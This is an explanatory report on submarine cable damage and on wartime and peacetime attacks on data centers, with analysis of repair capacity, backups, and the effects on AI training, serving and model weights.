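People who suspect sabotage point first to the length of the drags. An anchor and chain of the kind the *Eagle S* carried weigh over 100 metric tons, and a German naval captain argued that towing them takes considerable engine power and makes a lot of noise. One expert told Lloyd's List it was "highly implausible" that the *Yi Peng 3*'s crew missed a dragging anchor for a day and a half. Taiwanese prosecutors said the *Hong Tai 58* zigzagged over the cable and that its captain ordered the crew to drag the anchor.

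The timing and the politics also look suspicious. The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe nations investigate cut cables in the Baltic Sea* reported that two cables failed less than 24 hours apart in November 2024, and Germany and Poland said sabotage was likely. After the *Eagle S* incident a month later, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, described a coordinated pattern of attacks, according to Fortune (2024). Russia has a motive, since it wants to weaken support for Ukraine without starting a war with NATO. In 2023 its former president Dmitry Medvedev said that nothing, not even morality, prevented Russia from destroying its enemies' cables. Dragging a merchant ship's anchor is a cheap way to damage them and easy to pass off as an accident.

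Some evidence suggests that the cable damage in the Baltic is accidental. Anchors were damaging cables long before the present tensions. The Record cites a ship that dragged its anchor for about 180 miles in 2008 and damaged six cables. Sanctions have since brought more old, badly maintained ships into the Baltic, which would increase accidents. European officials told The Record that faults had not risen out of proportion to traffic. One official had heard that some captains leave an anchor down to avoid arguing with the crew about going out in bad weather to raise it.

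In January 2025, US and European officials said that intercepted communications and other secret intelligence pointed to inexperienced crews and poor maintenance, Newstalk ZB reported. A Norwegian official quoted by The Record added that Russia would not want to endanger its own oil exports through the Baltic. Stronge questions what a saboteur would gain, since a few extra breaks would add little to the 200 or so that the industry repairs every year. Critics reply that the intelligence agencies may have misjudged how ships behave or preferred an answer that avoided a confrontation with Russia.

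The two cases rely on different kinds of evidence, which Bayes' rule can combine. Suppose 1% of faults are deliberate, so the odds of intent are 1 to 99. If a very long anchor drag is ten times as common in deliberate cases as in accidents, finding one raises the odds to 10 to 99, or about a 9% chance of intent. Suppose investigators also find that the anchor was properly stowed and its lock worked, which is 20 times as common in deliberate cases. If the two signs are independent, the odds become 200 to 99, or about a 67% chance. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how most suspicious breaks may be accidents even though a few are probably deliberate.

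The *Fitburg* verdict is hard to reconcile with the view that every Baltic case was an accident, although an appeal could still overturn it. The intelligence assessments came before the verdict and concerned earlier incidents. But a crew can act deliberately without government orders, and the reported findings in the Finnish and Taiwanese cases concern only the crews.

Whether a cable was broken by accident or on purpose makes little difference to the repair, but it matters a great deal in planning for future breaks. An anchor dragged by accident hits whatever cables lie in the ship's path, while a saboteur can choose the few cables that a place needs most and cut the backup too. Accident statistics are therefore of little use for estimating the risk of several well-chosen cuts at once.

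### Many alternatives and few

The November 2024 cuts disabled a cable between Finland and Germany and another between Lithuania and Sweden, with almost no effect on users. The internet company Cloudflare saw little or no impact in the affected countries. Separate measurements showed slightly longer delays on only 20–30% of the paths tested and no visible loss of data.

The Red Sea had less spare capacity. One operator estimated that the loss of three cables there in February 2024 disrupted a quarter of the traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. A Houthi missile had hit a cargo ship, which then dragged its anchor for two weeks before it sank. The cables were still unrepaired in May, when two more failed off South Africa and internet service suffered in 12 countries. Kenya switched to another cable, but Tanzania had fewer alternatives and fared worse. Microsoft said the two incidents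 together reduced network capacity for most of its African regions.

In March 2024, an underwater landslide in a canyon off Côte d'Ivoire damaged four cables that ran close together. At least 16 countries in West and Central Africa reported problems. Mobile payments and cloud applications were disrupted for several days, and several Nigerian banks went offline.

A volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international cable in January 2022, and almost the whole country lost its connection. Repairs took about five weeks. Taiwan's Matsu Islands lost both of their cables in February 2023, and a microwave link restored only about 5% of the bandwidth. Satellites and radio can keep emergency calls and some banking going, but they cannot carry a country's normal traffic.

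The Gulf states fall between these examples. Less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth passes through Hormuz, so cuts there would hardly affect users elsewhere. According to Mauldin, a research director at TeleGeography, the land routes out of Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar may not have room for all the traffic, while most of the United Arab Emirates' cables land outside the strait. Saudi Arabia gets most of its bandwidth through cables in the Red Sea, which could be cut in the same war if Iran's Houthi allies joined in. The Maritime Executive points out that the region depends on both corridors and that conflict now threatens both.

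### What a cut does to training

A broken submarine cable has little effect on a training run inside one site, because the chips exchange their results over the site's own network. Companies normally load the training data in advance, and even streaming text from overseas would take little bandwidth, though video would need far more. A run that reads 15 trillion tokens of text in 90 days, at four bytes per token, would stream 60 terabytes at about 62 megabits per second, which many home connections can handle.

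The training run might still depend on people or services abroad. Engineers on another continent can't monitor it if the connection is lost, so somebody nearer has to restart it after a crash. A site that checks passwords or software licenses with an overseas server could stop working just because it can't reach that server. Both problems are easy to avoid if the owner looks for them beforehand.

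Links between sites matter more when a developer trains one model in several places. If damage cut the link in the earlier example to a tenth of its capacity, each exchange would take 160 seconds instead of 16. The developer could exchange corrections less often, continue at one site with fewer chips, or pause and later resume from a checkpoint. Submarine cable damage mainly threatens training that spans an ocean. Sites in the same country usually connect over land, where construction work is more likely than an anchor to break a cable.

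### What a cut does to users and backups

Users who live in a different country from the one where the model runs are much more exposed, because every request and answer has to cross the border. The text needs little bandwidth. At 100 tokens a second, an answer takes about 3.2 kilobits per second, so a million people reading answers at once would need 3.2 gigabits per second. Allowing ten times that for formatting and other overhead still uses only about 3% of a one-terabit link. But after a cut, these requests have to compete with video, business data and everything else that has moved to the surviving cables.

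Longer routes also add delay. A detour of 10,000 km adds about a tenth of a second to each round trip. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice, but a spoken conversation would feel slower. An AI agent that sends 200 requests one after another would lose 20 seconds, which matters little in a task that takes hours. Heavy congestion can add far more delay, and requests may fail.

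When a place loses all its connections, its people can use only the AI models already running there. A local copy helps only if the systems that check accounts and take payments are local too. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Gulf's national AI companies serve customers across the region over undersea cables. Losing those connections could cut Gulf users off from models hosted elsewhere, and could also leave an undamaged, fully powered Gulf data center unable to reach its customers.

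Cable damage also slows overseas backups, though this effect is less visible. A checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone. Sending a 14-terabyte checkpoint overseas, for example, takes about three hours at 10 gigabits per second and 31 hours at one. If the link slows that much, the developer may have no overseas copy from the past day. This matters only if something happens to the training site before the copying catches up, but in a war the same enemy might attack both the cables and the site.

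Cutting a cable doesn't expose model weights, because reading the traffic requires tapping a working cable or getting into the equipment at either end. Britain's cable cuts in 1914 helped it read German messages only because they pushed the messages onto cables where Britain could intercept them. A developer can guard against similar rerouting today by encrypting all data before it leaves the site, so that the route doesn't matter. It may be harder to control what engineers do when they are cut off from their usual systems. They might hurriedly copy weights to a new site or relax access rules to restore service, and those copies could then be stolen.

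## Protecting and repairing cables

A cable owner can try to prevent breaks, keep spare capacity to route around them, or repair them quickly. Prevention has kept the number of faults steady as the network has grown, but it can't stop them all. Repairs depend on a small fleet of aging ships and on governments letting those ships into their waters.

### Burial, armor and protection zones

Near the coast, where most damage happens, companies wrap cables in steel wire and bury them in the seabed. The right depth depends on what is likely to hit them. In the East China Sea, the anchors of stow nets sink up to three meters into soft sediment and cause about 15% of the world's cable faults, according to the ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026). Singapore requires cables within its port limits to withstand an anchor dropped by a very large oil tanker, which can mean burying them 4 to 12 meters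 deep.

Panayamadam (2026), in *Strengthening Subsea Cable Resilience Through Protection and Restoration*, credits better surveys, deeper burial, stronger armor and monitoring for a fall of more than 40% in faults per kilometer since 2010. Some of the fall may come from long ocean cables, which add thousands of kilometers in deep water, where anchors and trawls rarely reach. This added length would lower the rate per kilometer even if the shallow sections were no safer.

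Extra burial can still pay for itself. Recorded Future reports that repairs cost $1–3 million on average. At the present rate, a 10,000-kilometer cable has about one fault a year. Halving that rate over a 25-year life would avoid 12 or 13 repairs, saving about $25 million at $2 million each. But a deeply buried cable takes longer to dig up when it breaks.

Governments can also ban anchoring and trawling near cables. Australia does this in protection zones that extend up to 200 nautical miles offshore, and negligently damaging a cable can bring three years in prison, a fine of about $28,000, or both. New Zealand has ten zones and a fine of about $150,000. Such zones cost the government little, but crews lose fishing grounds. Beyond 12 nautical miles, a country can enforce the bans only against ships that fly its own flag. ITU also warns that zones can encourage companies to lay cables close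 together, where one event may damage them all.

Australia's low number of cable faults is weak evidence that its cable protection zones work. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that the ITU cites, attributes the low number to fewer cables, long distances between landmasses and a short continental shelf.

### Ship tracking, patrols and sensing

Most large ships broadcast their position. Software can compare those positions with cable charts and flag a ship that slows down over a cable, so someone can radio the crew before the anchor drops. Guard boats near the cable can also track and warn ships, using radar as well as the broadcasts. The ITU calls guard boats highly effective where other measures have failed, but costly and suitable only for short periods.

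NATO began a larger patrol mission, Baltic Sentry, in January 2025, with frigates, patrol aircraft and naval drones. Of the six main Baltic incidents since October 2023, three happened in the 15 months before the mission and three in the nearly two years since. The rate has slowed, but six incidents are far too few to show that the patrols are the reason. Patrols may be more useful to prosecutors than as a deterrent, because prosecutors need evidence before a suspect ship sails away. Finland boarded and seized the *Eagle S* and could investigate its officers, whereas the *Yi Peng 3* stayed under Chinese jurisdiction.

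The cable can also act as a sensor. Equipment on shore sends laser pulses down a fiber, and imperfections in the glass scatter some of the light back. Vibrations change the returning light, and the time it takes to return shows where along the cable they occurred. This technique, distributed acoustic sensing, works well on the short stretch between the beach and the landing station, where the ITU says it has detected unauthorized construction work in time. In the open ocean, it's still hard to match a sound to a particular ship. An alarm is also useful only if someone can reach the ship before it gets to the cable.

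### Spare routes and satellites

Separate routes and landing stations limit the effect of a break but don't prevent one. They are the most expensive measure. A new transoceanic cable usually costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes around 30 months to build, including 6 to 12 months for permits. The alternative route also needs enough free capacity. In February 2023, all five of Vietnam's working submarine cables were damaged at the same time, and the country lost 75% of its data transmission capacity, according to Recorded Future. Its telecom companies bought spare capacity over land, but with nearby repair ships busy, the last cable was not fully repaired until late November.

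Satellites provide 0.37% of US international capacity, according to Federal Communications Commission (FCC) figures cited by Recorded Future. Google's transatlantic Dunant cable, which opened in 2021, has a design capacity of 250 terabits per second. The Starlink satellites that SpaceX began launching in 2023 can each handle roughly 100 gigabits per second, so matching Dunant would take about 2,500 of them, all serving the same customers. Only a fraction of the constellation is above any one country at a time.

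A satellite link could still support limited AI services. A million people reading chatbot answers at once need about 32 gigabits per second, including generous overhead, which satellites could supply if banks and emergency services leave enough capacity. Bulk copying is less practical, since a full checkpoint can take more than a day to transfer at one gigabit per second. Because geostationary satellites orbit about 36,000 km up, they also add roughly half a second to each round trip of request and reply, though low-orbit satellites avoid most of that delay.

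### How a repair works

Engineers on land begin a repair by sending a pulse of light down the fiber and timing its echo from the break. Light travels about 200 km through fiber per millisecond, so an echo that returns after one millisecond has traveled 100 km to the break and 100 km back. Panayamadam says this method is accurate to about a kilometer. A fault that damages the insulation without breaking the fiber can be harder to locate. The table lists the typical repair stages and times from ITU.

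| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | Engineers test the cable from its landing stations | 1–3 days |
| Mobilizing | The operator finds a ship, loads matching spares and obtains permits | 3–5 days, often longer |
| Sailing | The ship travels to the fault | 2–5 days, over 10 in remote areas |
| Recovery | The crew hooks the cable, lifts it and cuts out the damaged part | Hours to several days |
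| Splicing | Technicians join in a new length of cable and test it | 1–3 days |
| Reburial | A remotely operated vehicle puts the cable back under the seabed | 1–2 days |
| Final test | The operator restores service | Under 1 day |

Together these stages take one to three weeks if nothing goes wrong. Each joint requires the ship to hold still for 24 hours or more, so bad weather can stop the work. Spares must match the original cable closely. A replacement repeater, which amplifies the signal along the cable, can take more than a year to make.

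Some repairs don't need a cable ship. In February 2023, a container ship's anchor cut four cables near Shantou, China, in water less than 15 meters deep, which was too shallow for a cable ship. A contractor that already had an arrangement in place found a local barge within hours and restored all four cables within three weeks.

### Too few ships, and ships kept waiting

About 70 ships in the world can repair submarine cables, but only 20–25 are dedicated to it under maintenance contracts or long-term charters, by ITU's count. Many of the others are busy laying new cable. Africa has one permanently stationed repair ship, in Cape Town, and it needs more than ten days to reach the north of the continent.

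The fleet is also old. Mauldin writes in *Market Forecast* that a purpose-built ship lasts about 40 years and a converted one at most 35, and expects 64% of maintenance ships to reach the end of their lives by 2040. Over the same period, the total length of cable should grow by 48%. Mauldin estimates that just maintaining present service will require 15 replacement ships and five additional ones, at a cost of about $3 billion, or $150 million per ship. Maintenance contracts usually run for one to three years, Panayamadam notes, while a new ship takes about 20 years to pay back its cost, so few companies want to order one.

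The average wait before a repair begins rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024. ITU attributes the increase mainly to permits and other regulation, because the numbers of repairs and ships hardly changed. But across 3,053 repairs from 2007 to 2024, the average wait was 22.7 days and the median was only 8. A few very long waits can raise the average far above the median, so the rise may reflect a small number of blocked repairs more than a general slowdown.

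Some of those delays are purely administrative. The longest repair on record took 947 days, and Panayamadam attributes the whole delay to regulation. When a cable failed in Indonesian waters in April 2024, Bangladesh lost a third of its internet capacity. Indonesia reserves coastal work for domestic ships, which delayed the repair by several weeks, and the cable was not back in service until late June.

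War can make it harder to get a cable repair permit and to hire a repair company. After the Red Sea breaks of February 2024, one cable operator expected permits to take up to eight weeks. According to Recorded Future, Yemen's government refused to let the owners of another cable begin work because one of them was a telecom company with a branch under Houthi control. Few repair companies were willing to enter the area, and those that were charged high premiums.

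Other governments have shown that administrative delays can be fixed. Malaysia permanently exempts foreign cable ships from its coastal shipping rules, and Singapore approves repairs in three to five working days. Britain, South Africa and the Netherlands authorize repair ships in advance. From 2007 to 2024, repairs began after an average of 3.7 days in Britain and two in South Africa, although nearby cable depots also help both countries. Panayamadam thinks advance agreements and 72-hour emergency permits could cut repairs in the Asia-Pacific from 30 days to under 10 without new ships. That seems optimistic, since sailing and the physical work alone can easily take 10 days.

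### Rules and proposals by late 2026

The European Union adopted an action plan on cable security in February 2025, covering prevention, detection, repair and deterrence. A Cable Security Toolbox followed in February 2026. It recommends more routes, better-protected landing stations, faster permits and new repair ships, and suggests that governments block sales of repair ships and depots to hostile foreign owners where necessary. The toolbox is not binding, but it came with funding for cable projects, which the EU Blue Economy Observatory's *€347 million to protect Europe’s submarine cables* (2026) describes. Paulic, in *European Commission approves new toolbox to reinforce safety of submarine cables*, reports a €20 million call for repair equipment to keep in ports and shipyards. The EU's binding rules are in its general cybersecurity law, NIS2, which requires digital infrastructure companies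 to report significant incidents to national authorities.

In the United States, the FCC licenses the cables that land there. License holders must report significant outages in an initial notice, an interim report and a final report. In August 2025 the FCC also adopted rules under which it will presumptively refuse licenses to companies controlled by foreign adversaries such as China. The same rules restrict equipment from suppliers the FCC considers a security risk and require plans for cybersecurity and physical security. They deal mainly with spying and hostile ownership, and would do little to prevent damage from dragged anchors. At the same time, the FCC proposed incentives for using American repair ships. A separate program already pays $5 million a year for each of two ships that the government can call on in an emergency, according to Besch and Brown.

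British law requires public telecom operators, including those that use submarine cables, to identify and reduce security risks, prepare for failures and report serious ones to the regulator, Ofcom. A parliamentary committee found in September 2025 that operators were often reluctant to reveal weaknesses to their rivals. Some in the industry want a confidential center where they could share threat information with the government.

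The international advisory body convened by ITU finished its work in July 2026. It asks each government to name a single contact for cable companies, clear repair ships and crews in advance, waive customs duties on spares, and have inspectors check that ships have secured their anchors. These measures are voluntary. *The Regulatory and Geopolitical Environment of Cable Faults and Maintenance* (Burdette, 2025) lists the EU, India, Australia and Japan among those considering or planning support for their own repair capacity, rather than relying entirely on the market.

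### Prevention or recovery

A little arithmetic helps to compare preventing breaks with repairing them faster. If a cable has λ faults a year and each takes T years to repair, it is out of service for a fraction of about λT of the time. For n cables that fail independently,

P(all down) ≈ (λT)ⁿ

If an island has two cables, and each has one fault a year that takes 40 days to repair, each cable is down about 11% of the time and the island has no working cable for about 4.4 days a year. Halving either the number of faults or the repair time cuts the time with no working cable to 1.1 days. Adding a third cable instead cuts it to about half a day.

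Since prevention and faster repair have the same effect here, the better investment is whichever is cheaper to improve. Better engineering took more than a decade to cut faults per kilometer by 40%. A government that issues permits slowly could take weeks off each repair, for very little money, by issuing them faster. For ordinary faults, the record suggests that quick recovery and spare routes are the next things to pay for, at least where permits are slow or cables are few. Prevention still matters, because if faults had grown in line with the network since 2013, much the same fleet would have to make about 350 repairs a year instead of 199.

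The arithmetic also assumes that cables fail independently and that ships can reach them, and an attacker could make both assumptions false. If someone cuts ten cables and the only available ship needs ten days to repair each, the last cable is back in service after 100 days. Besch and Brown warn that repair depots are vulnerable too, and that a coordinated strike on cables and ships could do extensive and lasting damage. An enemy might also keep the ships out. Recorded Future points to the Chinese coast guard's attempts to block Philippine supply boats in the South China Sea, and suggests that China could do the same to repair ships in a conflict over Taiwan.

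Relying on repair is risky when a hostile state can keep repair ships away. Prevention isn't a reliable substitute, because such a state can probably keep patrols away too, and burial protects cables much better against stray anchors than against deliberate cutting. Spare cables help only if some of them avoid the contested water. A place without such a route has to arrange alternatives before a war, such as land connections, satellite links for essential traffic, and AI models that already run on local computers.

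## Attacks on data center buildings

A local AI model is a useful backup for broken cables only if the building that houses it survives. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers from the air. Iran hit Amazon's cloud data centers in the Gulf in March, Russia began striking data centers in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine responded in October by hitting three that belong to the Russian search company Yandex. Customers who had a copy of their data far enough away generally recovered it. Accidental fires at data centers in France in 2021 and South Korea in 2025 destroyed the data of many customers who had no such copy.

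### The Gulf strikes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has data center regions around the world, including one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. On March 1, something hit one of the three availability zones in the UAE. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. The fire department shut off the building's electricity, including its generators, while it fought the fire, so the generators could not keep the data center running as they would in a grid failure.

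A second UAE zone lost power within hours. By March 3 Amazon had confirmed that drones "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The company said the strikes damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power, and that firefighting caused water damage in some cases, as quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Water can ruin servers in rooms that the explosion and fire did not reach.

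DroneXL (2026) counted 110 affected AWS services across the two regions, 25 of them fully disrupted. Christian reports outages at three large UAE banks, at payment companies, and at Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* calls this probably the first publicly confirmed combat damage to a very large data center run by an American company.

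Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supports the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The military does use AWS, and ran Anthropic's Claude on it for some intelligence work, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Nobody has shown that the strikes affected the military's work on AWS. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive American government work inside the United States, so the known harm fell mostly on businesses and their customers.

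### Why three zones were not enough

Amazon's zones within a region are physically separate but lie within about 100 km of each other, according to Fortune (2026). They are close enough to keep their copies of the data almost perfectly synchronized. They are also far enough apart that a fire or local power failure is unlikely to affect two of them, but a drone that can reach one zone can probably reach the others.

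AWS designs its services to survive the loss of one zone. Its main storage service kept running after the first UAE zone failed but broke down when the second followed, DroneXL reports. As a simplified example, suppose one zone stores the number A, another stores B, and the third stores A + B. Any two zones are enough to work out both numbers, but one zone alone is not. This arrangement takes 1.5 times the space of the original data, whereas a full copy in every zone would take three times. Amazon's real scheme is more complicated, but any such scheme can absorb only a limited number of losses.

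Many databases have a similar limit for a different reason. They keep three copies of the data and accept a change only when at least two copies confirm it. A copy that can't reach the other two can't detect whether they are gone or just disconnected and still processing customer orders. It stops accepting changes because, if it continued alone, the copies might end up with conflicting records of who owns what.

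The surviving zone can also run out of servers. Suppose customers in a region with three zones need 300 servers. To survive the loss of one zone, the region needs 150 servers in each, or 450 in total. If two zones are lost, the third has only half the servers customers need. Surviving the loss of two zones would take 300 servers in each, or 900 in total, and customers would have to pay for them even in years when no zone is lost.

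According to Nation Thailand, Amazon said the third UAE zone was working normally but that some services there suffered because they depended on the other two. The zones therefore shared two weaknesses, because one enemy could attack them all and parts of their software relied on each other.

A copy in a distant region avoids most of this. On March 2 Amazon told customers to move important data out of the UAE region, The Stack reported. But Christian notes that many banks, government agencies and hospitals are legally required to keep their data inside the country, so they had to wait for the local data centers to recover.

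### The data Amazon could not recover

In April, a second zone failed in Amazon's Bahrain region and took the whole region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). On September 15, about six months after the first strikes, Amazon said that it could not restore any data held only in the Bahrain region or only in mec1-az2, the UAE zone that burned on March 1.

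ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Amazon gave up on the data at two of the three damaged data centers, but Amazon's own statement refers to a zone and a region, either of which can contain several data centers. Amazon was still working to recover the other two UAE zones, including the second one that failed in March. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain reached several zones and exceeded what even the services spread across them could withstand.

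Amazon said most customers had already resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Customers in the Bahrain region had at least four weeks to do this between the first strike and the failure of the second zone. They would not have had that time if an attacker had disabled both zones on the same night. DefenseScoop reports that Bahrain had moved around 85% of its government data to the AWS region there since 2019, though it is unclear how much of that data was also stored abroad.

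Amazon promised an update on the UAE in the coming months and one on Bahrain in early 2027. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the submarine cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Attacks on both would be worse than attacks on either alone, because customers need working cables to move their data out. Moving 1,000 terabytes takes about nine days at 10 gigabits per second and three months at 1 gigabit per second. The threat has already affected construction plans, with the UAE reportedly reviewing its Stargate campus, which Iran has threatened by name.

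### Russian and Ukrainian strikes

Six months after the Gulf strikes, Russia began attacking data centers in Ukraine. The table lists the main strikes on both sides. The details come from Antoniuk's *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (2026), Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026), The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026), The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026), and ABC News.

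| Date (2026) | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sept. 23 | Internet providers' sites, Kyiv | Connection problems for about 100,000 households |
| Sept. 25 | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage, but services continued from backup sites |
| Sept. 26 | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown; several TV channels went off the air |
| Oct. 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire and complete shutdown |
| Oct. 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out of action |
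| Oct. 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| Oct. 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Company has said little about the damage |
| Oct. 18 | Data center serving VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Company has said little about the damage |
| Oct. 19 | Datagroup, Ukraine | Total loss of equipment and infrastructure |

Russia's Defense Ministry said the Ukrainian data centers handled intelligence for the army. By October 8, Russian forces had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. Utels, an internet provider whose core equipment was in a damaged building, restored service to most of its customers within about two hours. Another provider, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network.

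ABC News reports that Yandex had practiced for losing one of its six data centers. After the first strike, it moved work to its other sites, but its network connectivity fell to about 70% of normal, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. Drones then hit two more of the six within three days, far more than its drills had covered.

Email, taxis, food delivery and Yandex's AI assistant, Alisa, all had problems, and The Insider found disruption in at least six countries. Few users would have known that these services depended on a building in Sasovo. Some people could not withdraw money from Yandex Pay. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists outages at an airport, media websites and glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes. Arbitration courts reportedly had to postpone hearings.

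### How much Yandex's customers lost

On November 10 Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The other 2.84% was lost because equipment was severely damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza puts the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex said customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. Yandex sells those tools, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is consistent with what Amazon said about its customers in the Gulf.

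Yandex said in 2019 that it kept every file in its cloud storage in four zones. If each zone is in a different data center, at least one copy would survive the loss of any three. A customer who kept copies at only two of the six sites, chosen at random, would have had a 20% chance (3 of 15 possible pairs) of choosing two of the three sites that Ukraine hit. Rented virtual machines had no automatic copies, so customers had to back them up themselves or pay for the service.

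Yandex also arranged for three rivals to take on affected customers quickly. One was VK Cloud, which belongs to the same group as VKontakte, and drones hit a data center serving VKontakte about a week later. Switching providers gives customers little protection when the same enemy can reach both. Ukraine had stored critical data in allied European countries, where an ordinary Russian strike on Kyiv would not reach it, but ABC News notes that Russian law requires companies to keep their data in the country. Gulf banks face much the same problem, though Russia is large enough for its firms to move data farther away.

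### Yandex's supercomputers

Ukraine hit the data centers that housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers, two in Sasovo and one in Vladimir. The supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, and Yandex trained its YandexGPT language model on the two in Sasovo, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026).

Four specialists interviewed by the Russian outlet T-invariant were sure that the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) republished their reasoning. A data center that cools its servers with outside air can draw in smoke from a fire elsewhere in the building. Soot conducts electricity, so it can cause short circuits when it settles between the fine lines of a circuit board, and other products of the fire corrode the metal. The specialists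 expected cleaning to take months and replacing the chips to take years.

Yandex disagreed, saying on October 26 that all three machines were undamaged and that it was setting them up at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The specialists were inferring damage from the building's design. Yandex could inspect the machines, but it also had investors and customers to reassure. Even by its account, the machines were still being installed more than two weeks after the strikes, so an attack can stop AI training for weeks without damaging the chips.

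The damage would matter so much because of sanctions. Since 2022, American export controls have required a license to sell these chips to Russia, and Nvidia has stopped doing business there. A Russian company that loses A100s has to buy replacements through intermediaries, usually at a higher price, in small batches and without Nvidia's support. An American cloud company could order newer chips, though it might have to wait for them.

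The three machines have little computing power by American standards. The Insider reports that their combined speed is 50.36 petaflops in the high-precision arithmetic used to rank supercomputers. An H100 peaks at about 67 teraflops in the same arithmetic, so about 750 H100s would match all three machines. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million. Smugglers could plausibly supply several hundred H100s, so replacing the machines might not take "years" if Yandex had to replace only the chips.

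### Attacks and plots outside war

In the best-known peacetime plot against a data center, Seth Pendley, a Texan, planned to bomb an Amazon facility in Virginia. The FBI arrested him in April 2021, after a member of the public reported his posts on an online forum. His supposed explosives supplier was an undercover FBI employee. Pendley hoped to "kill off about 70% of the internet", according to the Justice Department, and later received a ten-year sentence. He badly overestimated the effect of destroying one building. Amazon had many data centers in Virginia, and availability zones are designed to keep services running if a single one is lost.

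A bomb in Nashville did more damage to communications, although that may not have been its purpose. On Christmas Day 2020 a man blew up his vehicle and himself outside an AT&T network building. The FBI found no broader ideological motive. The building lost its outside power, and fire and water then disabled the generators. Batteries kept the equipment running for a few hours, but when they ran down, emergency phone lines failed in parts of several states. The sequence of failures was similar to the one in the Gulf, although the explosion was much smaller and did not hit the equipment directly.

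Anti-technology extremists have carried out sabotage more recently, but the confirmed attacks in Berlin were on the electricity supply and did not require anyone to enter a data center. Anarchists claimed responsibility for an arson in September 2025 that cut power to about 50,000 customers, and said they were targeting a technology park whose companies work on AI, robotics and defense. In January 2026, a militant group claimed responsibility for another arson that left about 45,000 households without power, some for more than four days. The group complained in a letter about the energy that AI data centers use.

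Peacetime attackers have so far been few, and weak compared with an air force. A company can reasonably expect guards and police to stop most people like Pendley, but it can do little by itself against a state's drones. Even a small group may still cause an expensive interruption, and such attacks can become much more likely if public anger at AI grows.

### Two fires and their backups

Accidents provide better evidence about backups than attacks do, because investigators can usually examine the site and publish what they find. On March 10, 2021, a fire in Strasbourg destroyed one of four data centers at a site owned by OVHcloud, a French cloud company, and damaged another. OVHcloud had to shut down all four because they stood next to each other. The internet company Netcraft counted about 3.6 million websites offline. Facepunch, which makes the online game *Rust*, permanently lost the data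 on 25 of its European servers.

Some customers had paid for backups and lost those too. In January 2023 a commercial court in Lille ordered OVHcloud to pay one of them about €100,000. The contract had promised to keep the backup physically isolated from the main server, but both were in the building that burned. The customer would have seen nothing wrong before the fire, because the backup ran on schedule and would have worked after a disk failure or a mistaken deletion.

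South Korea's government made a similar mistake on a larger scale by keeping no copy of G-Drive, a shared storage system for civil servants' work files, outside its data center in Daejeon. On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire there while workers were moving the backup power equipment. The fire burned for about 22 hours and forced 709 government systems offline, though it directly destroyed fewer than 100. Officials could restore many of the others from copies, but they could not restore G-Drive, which held about 858 terabytes of files.

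The Interior Ministry said G-Drive was too large to back up externally. At 10 gigabits per second, a full first copy would have taken about eight days, and later backups would have needed only the files that had changed, so cost and old equipment were probably bigger obstacles than size. About 125,000 officials used the system. Some ministries had told their staff to save everything there instead of on their own computers, which eliminated the local copies that most offices have by accident.

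Both fires also involved equipment meant to keep a data center running. In Daejeon, the backup batteries started the fire, and in Strasbourg, investigators traced the first flames to the rooms that held the batteries and power converters.

### Training runs and weights

None of these attacks and fires is publicly known to have destroyed a frontier training run or exposed a frontier model's weights. One reason is that frontier training happens elsewhere. The damaged Gulf sites are known mainly for ordinary cloud services, Yandex's supercomputers are far smaller than the largest American campuses, and G-Drive held office documents. Nobody has yet had to restart a frontier run after losing the whole site, so estimates of how long that would take are guesswork.

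The evidence about stored files applies more directly, because weights are files. They are also comparatively small. The data that Yandex's customers lost would take up as much space as 50,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model. If a developer loses every copy of its weights in a strike, it will probably be because it limited copies for secrecy or because nobody checked where they were, rather than because copying was difficult.

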